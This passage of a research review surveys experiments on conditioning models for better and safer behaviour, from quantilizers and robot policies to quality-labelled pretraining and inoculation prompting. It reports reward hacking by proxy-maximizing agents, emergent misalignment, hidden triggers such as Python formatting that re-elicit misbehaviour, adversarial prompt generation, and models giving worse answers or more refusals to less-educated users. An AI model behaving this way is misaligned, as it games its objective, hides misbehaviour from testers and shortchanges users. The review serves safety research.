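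In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately look for actions outside the training data. In their toy problem, which has a single decision, an action a earns 1 − a². The data contain only actions further than 0.5 from zero, so the best recorded reward is just under 0.75. Neither the Decision Transformer nor a version that predicts its own target return could reach the better actions closer to zero. Lin and Zhang's method moves the Decision Transformer's action in steps that raise a critic's estimate of its value, then uses the highest-rated action along the way. It reached the better actions, and adding it to an existing model improved results on all but one of the benchmark tasks they tried.

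The critic estimated the shape of the curve correctly because the reward was smooth. If the reward had dropped sharply somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the records would have looked the same, and the critic would have steered the policy into that drop.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Decision Transformer still generally performs worse when the requested return is much too high or too low, and that operators usually request more than the highest possible return anyway. The paper's model includes the target return in its representation of the situation, which shortens the input by a third and improves on the standard model's scores.

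### Quantilizers with a deliberately flawed score

In all these benchmarks, the score is what the researchers want to maximize. Carey tested quantilization on three tasks by giving the agent a proxy score and using the true score only for evaluation.

| Task | True performance | Proxy score | Human demonstrations | Size of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish in few steps | How far right the car is at each step | 901 | 9 |
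| Hopper | Stay upright and move forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Game score | 380 | 4 |

Carey played Mountain Car himself. He and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours, though his separate counts for the two of them add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from an existing dataset. For each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and cloned only the top fraction q, using q = 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%. His description of the method gives a narrower range, from 50% to 12.5%. He trained five copies of each quantilizer and compared them with a plain imitator and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

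The reinforcement learners exploited loopholes in the proxy rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, collecting points for its position, and never crossed the finishing line. The hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. All three earned high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers earned higher true scores on every task.

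Only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly outperformed plain imitation. Quantilizers with a larger q gained little in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the reinforcement learners but not of imitation.

The theory had suggested a different order. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks with a guarantee for quantilizers, because the part the score leaves out can only do harm there. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, which can be below the imitator's performance. It also applies to a perfect sampler from the demonstrators' best games, whereas Carey's networks had to learn from a finite sample, which was four games at q = 1%. In Mountain Car and Hopper the proxy score rose as q fell, as it should, but in Video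 Pinball it showed no clear trend. The pinball networks seem to have failed to imitate good play before the flaw in the score could matter.

The quantilizer probably succeeded on Hopper because, in the human runs, more forward lean went along with better performance, so the top 1% by lean were also good runs. The reinforcement learner searched outside the range of human runs, where leaning forward makes the robot fall. This result supports the simplest argument for quantilizers, that a flawed score can be useful for selecting among people's behaviour even if maximizing it gives terrible results, but it comes from one setting of q on one simulated robot.

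### Beating every demonstrator by removing their mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that surpassed all the players they learned from, without giving the models a score, label or target. The models had 50 million parameters and trained on the text of games played on Lichess in 2023, drawn from about a billion. They never saw a board, the rules, the players' ratings or any reward. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

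Low temperature can help an imitator outperform even a single imperfect demonstrator. Suppose a player finds the best of 20 legal moves 60% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. The best move then has a 62% probability, and each of the others has 2%. An imitator that samples normally plays as well as the player, while one that always takes the most probable move plays perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any such player, and also for a group in which each member is expert in one kind of position and plays randomly elsewhere.

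Lowering the temperature gave a small gain on most moves and a large gain on a few. The test used positions from 100 games played by the model trained only on players rated up to 1000. Stockfish estimated that moves at very low temperature gave the model an average 40.0% chance of winning, compared with 37.8% at normal temperature. The chance rose by more than five percentage points in some positions, presumably those where individual players often blunder. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

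Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve on them because those players vary less in the moves they choose. They found that variety in common positions fell as the rating cap rose. A majority vote among players helps only if their mistakes differ, so low temperature raises the quality ceiling only until the remaining mistakes are ones that most demonstrators share.

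Low temperature also changes the safety argument, because it can make an imitator either safer or more dangerous than its demonstrators. A courier imitator that always took the most common action would never run a red light that one driver in 200 runs, but it would always roll through a stop sign that 60% of drivers roll through. Small majorities can also add up over a trip. If 51% of drivers close the gap to the vehicle in front at each of 20 steps, and 20 closings in a row cause a crash, the drivers crash about 1.4 times in a million trips and this imitator crashes every time. The ceiling P(B)/P(G) does not apply to low-temperature sampling, which does not condition on anything.

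Asking a chess model to play like a stronger player is closer to conditioning. One way to do this is to filter the training data by rating. Each of the Maia programs, which Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate their ratings, imitates players from one band, such as 1500 to 1600. A model trained on players of all ratings may also do some of this conditioning by itself. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a chess model to predict the next move and then tested whether linear formulas could estimate the players' ratings from its internal activity. The average error was 150 rating points. This error is hard to judge because most of the games were between players rated from 1550 to 1900, so he also trained a formula to tell players below 1550 from players above 2050. In the final layers, the skill estimate influences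 which move the model chooses.

If so, the model plays at roughly the strength it infers from the game so far, and one of its own blunders could count as evidence that the player is weak. Raising the model's internal estimate of skill would then amount to conditioning on a high rating without any label in the data. However, formulas trained on networks with random weights also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen finds peculiar. Some of what the formulas detect may therefore come from the text of the game rather than from what the model learned.

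### Robots asked for their better actions

The largest test on physical robots is in *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025). The robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The company conditions the model on advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after an action than it usually is from the same situation. A value function estimates the advantage, and the model receives the estimate as an input during training. At run time, the operator asks for actions with a high advantage.

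Training starts with a general model that has learned from recorded data. For each new task, the company records the robots' own runs and the corrections people make when they step in. It then updates the value function on this experience, relabels the actions and retrains the model. Afterwards, the robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make drinks on a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, throughput (the work finished in a given time) more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half.

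Halving the failure rate can double throughput by itself only if the robot initially failed on at least two thirds of its attempts, assuming every attempt takes the same time. At lower failure rates, some of the gain must come from working faster.

These figures also measure the effect of the whole method, so they don't show how much the conditioning contributed. The human corrections alone should help a lot, as they do in DAgger, and the robots also collected a lot of new practice data on each task.

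Unlike a target return, which labels a whole episode, an advantage label averages over luck and can pick out a good action in the middle of a failed run. But conditioning on it selects actions at every step, so the limit on bad events loosens with every action, as it did for the van that chose one step at a time. Retraining on the robots' own runs loosens the limit further.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes this pattern of collecting experience in batches and updating the model between rounds, and notes that the pauses allow independent validation of each new version before deployment. A robot that learned after every action would lack this practical safeguard, which depends on validators checking for more than task success.

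### Counting rare harm as the target rises

None of these experiments measured how the frequency of rare harmful acts changes as the operator asks for better performance. Carey came closest by plotting the average loss from whatever the score left out at each value of q, but an average over episodes doesn't distinguish a small loss in every episode from a rare large one. A robot's failure rate doesn't measure harm either, since a badly folded shirt counts as a failure and a robot may pinch someone's hand while completing its task. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the possible negative consequences of transformers' errors in such settings were underexplored. Research on safe reinforcement learning tracks a safety cost alongside the return, but again usually as an average. *Physical AI* recommends that robot evaluations report the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents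 along with success.

The usual number of test runs is far too small to show whether a high target makes rare harms more common. Suppose demonstrators do something harmful in one episode in 1,000, and a high target makes it ten times as common. With 30 runs per target, there is a 74% chance of seeing no harm at all. It would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and thousands to estimate the increase. Running that many episodes is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot.

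Carey's pinball task already has most of what such a test needs, since it includes code that detects when the ball is between the two bumpers. A researcher could measure the share of games with a trapped ball among the human players and at each value of q, then compare the increase with the limit of 1/q. There are just 380 human games, so the comparison would work only if people trap the ball fairly often. If chance affects how the ball bounces, the increase could exceed the limit, as it did when the van met a closed bridge.

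## Experiments that train language models on quality labels

Unlike a simulated robot's episodes, text doesn't come with an exact score, so something has to rate the training text before a developer can ask a language model for good text. Because there are billions of words to rate, another program usually does it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a language model on evidence about what people prefer. Putting quality labels on the training data is the most literal way to do that. The model learns what text with each label looks like, much as a return-conditioned policy learns what episodes with each return look like.

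### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Their method, conditional training, has four steps:

1. Split every document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score each sentence or line with an automatic scorer.
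3. Insert a "good" token before it if the score meets a threshold, and a "bad" token if it doesn't.
4. Train the model on everything, tokens included, with the ordinary logarithmic loss.

The operator generates text by starting the model with the "good" token and setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero. The researchers left these tokens off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability. They found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. They tried the method on three kinds of unwanted text.

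| Unwanted text | Scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Personal data | Scrubadub, a set of pattern rules plus a name recognizer | Detected items per character |
| Untidy Python code | pycodestyle, a style checker | Breaches of Python's style guide per character |

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The comparison methods were ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. Filtering drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences. The last two methods come from reinforcement learning and weight the training text by the exponential of its reward. One of them first subtracts a learned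 estimate of the expected reward.

On offensive language, the ordinary model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and the conditionally trained model's text scored 0.0011, about 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. The two exponential methods did only slightly better than ordinary pretraining.

Each model's estimated KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, served as a measure of lost general ability. By this measure, filtering lost the most ability on the personal data and code style tasks. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between ability and avoiding unwanted text on the offensive language task, and no other method beat it on both counts on any task. It also slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, though its output was a little less varied. On HumanEval,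 a test of writing working programs, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining, and only filtering closed the gap. Filtering had looked worst for code by KL divergence, so KL divergence is an imperfect guide to ability.

Labels worked better when they were used from the start of training than when they were added later. On personal data, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway through training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The runs that added labels late were at a disadvantage, though, because adding new tokens to a finished vocabulary visibly lowered quality for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run.

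The threshold decides how much text counts as good. For personal data and code style, Korbak and colleagues set it at zero, so a single detected name or style error made a sentence bad. For offensive language, they set it at a toxicity score of 0.00056. A perfect imitator of "good" sentences would therefore average less than 0.00056, but the trained model averaged twice that. One reason may be that Detoxify scored the training text sentence by sentence but the output in longer pieces. Another may be that the operator put "good" in front of only the first sentence. In the tests on offensive language and personal data, the software then kept the model from generating either label, so later sentences had none.

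### What a "good" label selects

The same programs labelled the training data and scored the output. The thirteenfold improvement is therefore in toxicity as measured by Detoxify, and an insult that Detoxify misses is not counted in either the labels or the results. Scrubadub's recognizer flags the names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence about Napoleon at Waterloo can count as a leak of personal information, while "the widow above the bakery has cancer" may pass. A style checker accepts tidy code that gives the wrong answer, which may be part of why the model trained with labels did worse on HumanEval.

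To see the effect of such gaps, suppose one sentence in 100 is an insult, half the insults are crude and half polite, and the classifier catches nearly all the crude ones but none of the polite ones.

| Kind of sentence | Share of the data | Chance of a "good" label | Share of output after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 95% | 99.46% |
| Crude insult | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Polite insult | 0.5% | 100% | 0.53% |

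Insults have fallen by a little less than half, and polite insults are slightly more common than before, although the classifier's count of insults has fallen by a factor of 47.

Scorers often learn from other scorers' labels and pick up their mistakes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic from about 250,000 pages labelled by an earlier automatic system called TTP. TTP also labelled the test pages, so the new classifier is marked correct when it repeats TTP's consistent mistakes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model rate a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then used two cheaper models to rate the rest and kept the higher of the two ratings. Taking the higher rating catches more unsafe text but also marks more harmless text as unsafe.

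Labels for general quality have a similar problem. Usually, a classifier is trained to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages, so its score measures resemblance to the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compares this method with importance sampling, which selects text that matches the reference set more faithfully. Importance sampling produced models that predicted the reference set better, but the classifier, unlike importance sampling, also filters the reference set in practice, which improves results on later tasks. A classifier score is therefore most useful for removing bad pages. There is less reason to trust it to pick the best page from a thousand decent ones, and selecting only the highest-scoring pages can bring average quality back down when the score is flawed.

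### How much a label can change

If a fraction f of the sentences is labeled "good", the ceiling P(B)/P(G) becomes P(B)/f. The label can make a sentence at most 1.11 times as likely when f is 90%, and at most twice as likely when f is 50%. The polite insults in the table became 1.06 times as likely, which is exactly 1/f, because the classifier labeled all of them "good".

This also limits the benefit. If one sentence in 1,000 is brilliant, a label that covers half the data can raise the share to two in 1,000 at most. A common binary label can remove a lot of bad text, as it did in these experiments, but it can't make an average model write exceptionally well. A label for the top 1% could, because it can make brilliant sentences up to 100 times as common. It could also raise polite insults from 0.5% of the output to 50%, if the classifier scored them highest.

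However, f depends on the context. A hostile user can paste in a conversation that hardly ever continues politely in the training data. If only one continuation in 100 would earn "good" there, asking for "good" may make harms that the classifier misses up to 100 times as likely as they would be in that conversation without the label. Repeating the label also weakens the limit. If 90% of sentences are good in every context and the operator asks for "good" before each of 20 sentences, the probability of a particular passage can grow by a factor of about 8.

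Korbak and colleagues used another language model, InstructGPT, to write prompts that would make their models produce bad outputs. It started from a pool of prompts known or designed to do this. In each of ten rounds, it was given four prompts from the pool, with the most successful ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote 20 new ones. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds on offensive language and personal data, the conditionally trained model's bad-output score was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. On personal data, a model given labels only in late fine-tuning did as badly after one round as the model given labels from the start did after ten. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on offensive language and the least robust on personal data.

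All the models got worse round after round, with no sign of levelling off by the tenth. This result covers only harms the scorer detects, and nobody measured whether the prompts also brought out harms it misses.

### Labels with more than two levels

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a general recipe for fine-tuning. The developer divides the scores into K bins, gives each bin a token, trains on replies with their tokens in front, and requests the top bin at run time. If the bins hold equal amounts of data, the top token covers 1/K of the data, and conditioning on it can make a reply up to K times as likely. With ten bins, the top token is already a much stronger condition than "good" usually is in pretraining, and 1,000 bins would match a quantilizer that samples from the top 0.1%.

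Sodhi and colleagues used only two bins in their main experiment. A model with 82 million parameters learned from customer-service conversations and then wrote its own replies. A reply scored 1 if an automatic measure rated it close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored 1 after fine-tuning on most of this data.

| Conversations | Base model | Fine-tuned on top replies only | Fine-tuned on all replies, asked for the top bin |
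|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (retail) | 27.6 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| MultiWoz (travel and bookings) | 13.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| TaskMaster-3 (cinema tickets) | 44.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

The conditioned model's gains are real but small. Human judges who compared 100 sets of replies also preferred it, rating it 2.36 out of 3 for similarity to the human reply, against 1.98 for the base model. Much of what separates a 1 from a 0 is probably luck that conditioning can't reproduce, because a customer's question usually has several sensible answers and the model can't know which one the human agent chose.

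Keeping the poor replies helped most when data was scarce. With a fifth of the data, the conditioned model beat the one trained only on top replies by two points on both ABCD and MultiWoz. With four fifths, the advantage shrank on ABCD and reversed on MultiWoz. As Sodhi and colleagues raised the cut-off for "top" replies, the model trained only on those replies improved and then got worse, partly because the strictest cut-off left only the original human replies.

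They also tried Quark, which repeats the whole process and collects fresh replies from the latest model in every round. By the fifth round, it outperformed the model trained on a fixed set. As with any retraining on selected output, the ceiling on improvement is then relative to a base that changes with each round.

Numbers can replace the tokens. A forum post, *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, offers software that gives a language model its reward as a number, which a learned linear function converts into an input for the network. Its author hopes this will lose less information than tokens do, and suggests trying to request a reward of 2 from a model whose training data had a maximum of 1. That would give up a safety advantage of tokens, since an operator with a "good" token can only request something the data contained. A reward of 2 has f = 0, and robot policies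 given requests of that kind sometimes failed.

### Labels for source and content

Labels can help training even when they don't rate quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of it, then drops the addresses near the end of training so that the model also works without them. Pretraining needed up to 33% less time to reach the same performance, although the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. Beginning the finished model's prompts with a suitable address improved its results further and reduced harmful output.

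Under the 1/f ceiling, conditioning on the address of a site that supplied one document in 10,000 (f = 0.0001) can make an output up to 10,000 times as likely. The address makes whatever that site publishes more likely, so the safety of the request depends on the site's record, which a person can check.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels for the hidden properties of each text. The models that always received labels got less practice at inferring those properties, so they were worse at it than the other models when the test prompt was short and had no label. They caught up when the prompts were longer.

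All these labels share a channel with the text, and a long enough text can outvote them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If f now stands for the source, an ordinary model predicts

P(next word given the text so far) = sum over sources f of P(next word given the text so far and f) × P(f given the text so far).

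The second factor is the model's estimate of what context it is in, and whoever writes the text controls that estimate. For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit push the model towards writing like Reddit. If the model receives f as a reliable input, the second factor drops out.

Castillo and colleagues therefore built Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters in which a separate network processes the labels. The part that writes text can use that network's output but can't change it. Each of the 844 possible labels describes a feature of the upcoming text, such as its topic or tone. The features come from another language model's internal activity, and each training passage is labeled with some features it has and some it lacks. The researchers also spliced unrelated passages together, so that the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to use the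 labels. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts the next ones itself.

The resulting model was easier to steer than comparable open models, and it kept following its labels under adversarial prompts that made those models stop following steering instructions. A smaller version with 400 million parameters beat a matched model without a separate channel, which is better evidence that the design made the difference. Separating the channels protects against a hostile user who pastes in a long conversation, but it doesn't make a request less extreme. Three unrelated features that each appear in a tenth of passages occur together in one passage in 1,000, so an operator with 844 features can easily request a combination that no passage in the data has.

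### Labelling against removing

Russo's treatment of filtering and return-conditioning implies that, with unlimited data, training only on "good" text would give the same model as training on all the text with quality labels and conditioning on "good". With limited data, the models can differ because filtering repeats the remaining documents more often on a fixed training budget, while labelling also lets the model learn from the text that filtering would remove.

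*Introspective X Training* (2026) compares labelling lower-quality text with filtering it out. The researchers sorted text into quality tiers and labelled every document with its tier, then trained some models on all the tiers and others on only the top one, two or three. For a fixed collection of text, training on everything with labels beat discarding the lower tiers. Training on the top tier alone began to make the model worse after about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers conclude that labelling is better for improving performance, but that filtering works well for suppressing an ability.

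Maini and colleagues found that filtering can also make a model less safe. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, instruction-tuned them on data that included refusals, and then trained them briefly on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Attackers' success rates after the mathematics training were as follows.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
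|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety rating of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus essays on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

The researchers think the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one because it had never seen unsafe material and hadn't learned to respond to it. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the gap is five points. Much of the improvement also came from adding text. Tice and colleagues likewise reduced misalignment by adding documents, without labels.

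The harmfulness tag works differently from a "good" token. Maini and colleagues inserted it at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag is roughly 5% of its estimated probability that the current passage is unsafe. When generating, the software looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate continuations where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the others. This procedure doesn't sample from a conditional distribution, so the ceiling of 1/f doesn't apply to it. As with the van that chose one step at a time, discarding half of the options at every token can add up to a great deal of selection.

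As in the tests of Korbak and colleagues, labels had to be introduced early to work well. When the tag appeared only in instruction tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the extra mathematics training, compared with about 8% when it appeared in pretraining. This is one of the firmer findings here because two different set-ups agree on it, although both used models that are tiny by current standards.

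A model trained on quality labels can still produce the bad behaviour. Conditional training teaches it what toxic sentences look like, and anyone with unrestricted access to the model can start it with the "bad" label and get them. This hardly matters for offensive language, since a user who wants insults can write them. It matters more for knowledge that few people have, such as how to make a weapon. Castillo and colleagues mention work by O'Brien and colleagues that removes such knowledge from the pretraining data, so that malicious fine-tuning has less to bring back. A developer can filter out dangerous knowledge and label offensive language.

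### Bad behaviour under an instruction that asks for it

Labels can also go on fine-tuning data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted part in front of such data, then use the model without the instruction. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When half the data was in Spanish and half in French, a model trained without the instruction answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, while one trained with the instruction on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

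The more serious use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, also starts to lie and praise dictators in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues put the label "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of such training data. This greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour on three datasets, one of which only expressed odd tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

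Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. If the model already expects an evil assistant to write insecure code, training puts little pressure on it to change its behaviour elsewhere. The instruction's content matters, since one that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention errors in the code had no effect. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that instructions which bring out more of the bad behaviour before training suppress more of it afterwards, so developers can test candidates before training. Finding a strong instruction can be difficult. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such instructions often fail to produce the behaviour, perhaps because the original model refuses. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

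In conditional training, the model trains on text that follows the label "good", and the ceiling describes what it learned to write there. If every training example for an inoculated model includes the instruction, the model never trains without it. Its good behaviour in ordinary use, where the instruction is absent, then depends on how the network happens to distinguish the two cases.

That separation is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could bring suppressed behaviour back fairly easily. One was a plain remark about the code the model writes, which their paper gives as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. Either wording is plausible, because *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models' misbehaviour was triggered by the inoculation prompt itself, by harmless instructions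 of a similar form, and even by instructions with the opposite meaning. Misbehaviour was rarer but still occurred when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

Dubiński and colleagues also show that a model can treat a feature of its training data as a label, even though nobody wrote one. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to code, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

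| Insecure code in the mixture | Questions asked with | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | No instruction | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Python formatting | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python formatting | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The model would have looked nearly perfect to a developer who ran only the plain questions. In another test, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. The models had learned to condition on Python formatting and on fish, just as Korbak and colleagues' models learned to condition on "bad". The network responds to anything sufficiently similar to a label, not only to an exact match.

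*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures this similarity inside the network. Prompts that produced internal activity closer to the inoculation prompt's recovered more of the suppressed behaviour, and this closeness predicted how much they recovered better than similarity in wording did. A tester who knows the inoculation prompt could rank thousands of candidate prompts this way and try the closest ones before release. With an accidental label, such as the fish, the tester would first have to guess what the model had been conditioning on.

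## Experiments on prompts: the quality of the context and expert personas

Fine-tuning turned fish and Python formatting into labels, but ordinary text also contains clues that a model can condition on. Careless code tends to be followed by more careless code, and a specialist's paragraph by more of the specialist's work. A model that has learned to continue text should therefore match the skill that its context implies, as chess models seem to do with the strength of the players. If so, flawed context should lower the quality of the output, and signs of expertise should raise it.

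Suppose half the programmers in a model's training data are careful and get one function in ten wrong, while the other half are careless and get half of theirs wrong. A perfect imitator averages its predictions over the two kinds of programmer, weighted by how likely each is to be the author given the file so far.

| Earlier functions in the file | Chance that the author is careful | Chance that the next function is wrong |
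|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| Three correct ones | 85% | 16% |
| Three wrong ones | 1% | 50% |

Good context can bring the model up to the level of the careful programmers but no further. Bad context lowers quality and also weakens the safety argument. The opening of a file is a condition like any other, so the probability of a bad event B is at most P(B)/P(G), where G is the event that the file opens that way. About 6% of these files open with three wrong functions, so that opening can make any bad event up to 16 times as likely, even when the user asks for nothing unusual.

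### Buggy examples before a new task

The classic test of this effect is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on code from GitHub. The researchers took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with errors such as an off-by-one or a one-character slip. The code usually ran but gave a wrong answer. They had Codex models of several sizes solve 158 HumanEval problems. Each prompt began with three other solved problems, whose solutions were either all correct or all buggy.

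The models wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. Skill matching predicts this growing gap, because a larger model is better both at detecting that the examples are wrong and at writing correct code when the context calls for it.

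Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, which suggests that good context raises quality. But examples also show a model what kind of answer to give, even when they are buggy, so the comparison between buggy and correct examples is better evidence that the model responds to quality.

The researchers doubted another explanation, that the buggy examples confused the model because they were so unlike its training data, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that should be common there. They classed the result as misalignment because the model could write better code than it did and, they assumed, could learn to recognise when the user wanted better code. They expected the same pattern with insecure code, and suggested labelling the training data by quality and conditioning on the "high quality" label. Korbak and colleagues later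 did this for code style.

### Flaws in the code itself

Other experiments put the flaw inside the program the model has to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct solutions to HumanEval problems and reversed one operator, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. They kept only changes that made the solution fail a test, then cut the program off after the change and asked a model to complete it. The figures below are the percentages of completions that passed all tests, for two models trained only to predict text and code.

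| Start of the program | CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | InCoder, 6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.9 | 50.6 |
| One operator reversed | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Left out, so the model starts afresh | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Most suspicious line rewritten first | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Reversed operator kept, finished program then repaired | 23.6 | 25.2 |

The drop is far larger than in the two-programmer example, and skill matching can't be the whole cause. The flawed opening stays in the program, so the model has to work around the error. A very good programmer might also fail if they couldn't edit the earlier lines. Dinh and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model would treat a flawed opening as a hint and at worst discard it, and so do no worse than with no opening at all. But plain completion doesn't let the model discard the opening. In the Codex experiment, the flaws were in other programs,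 so the task was equally hard in both conditions.

Newer models still reproduce bugs, though not always because of flawed context. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 546 real bugs from Java projects. The models saw the code just before each bug and wrote the next line, which the researchers compared with the old buggy line and the fixed one. GPT-4 was correct 12.3% of the time, compared with 29.9% on ordinary code. On average, 44% of the models' errors exactly matched the historical bug, and for GPT-4o 83% did.

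The code the models read wasn't buggy at that point, so they weren't matching a careless author. They may have memorised the buggy version, or the wrong line may be the natural one to write, which would explain why a person wrote it. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found a similar preference for bugs over fixes, although the models had seen fewer bugs than fixes in training. If that result is reliable, the frequency premise fails here, because a perfect imitator of the training data would write the fix more often. However, the test bugs had got past people's checks, and the way the researchers collected them may have favoured bugs that look natural.

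In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), four recent models adapted existing code to a new setting, where some of it no longer worked. They often overlooked these bugs and copied them. The paper attributes this to the models relying on whether code looks correct locally and ignoring the constraints of its new surroundings. The models failed to notice the errors, and code of this kind gives no sign that its author was careless.

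None of these studies repeats the Codex comparison on a recent assistant by putting unrelated buggy examples before a new task. The skill-matching effect is therefore well supported in a 2021 model that was close to a plain imitator, but uncertain in the assistants of 2025 and 2026. Later training that rewards programs for passing tests should weaken the effect, because it rewards correct code regardless of the context.

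### Signs of an unskilled user

Context can also suggest low skill by describing the person who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those given without a biography. The biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

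On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On SciQ, the effects were smaller, and GPT-4's slight decline for less educated users wasn't significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. A user's country mattered much less when the user was highly educated, although Claude did significantly worse for Iranian users on both sets of questions.

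Some of Claude's loss came from refusals, which couldn't count as correct answers. It declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, so the extra refusals could account for up to about seven points of lost accuracy. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its loss on TruthfulQA came from wrong answers.

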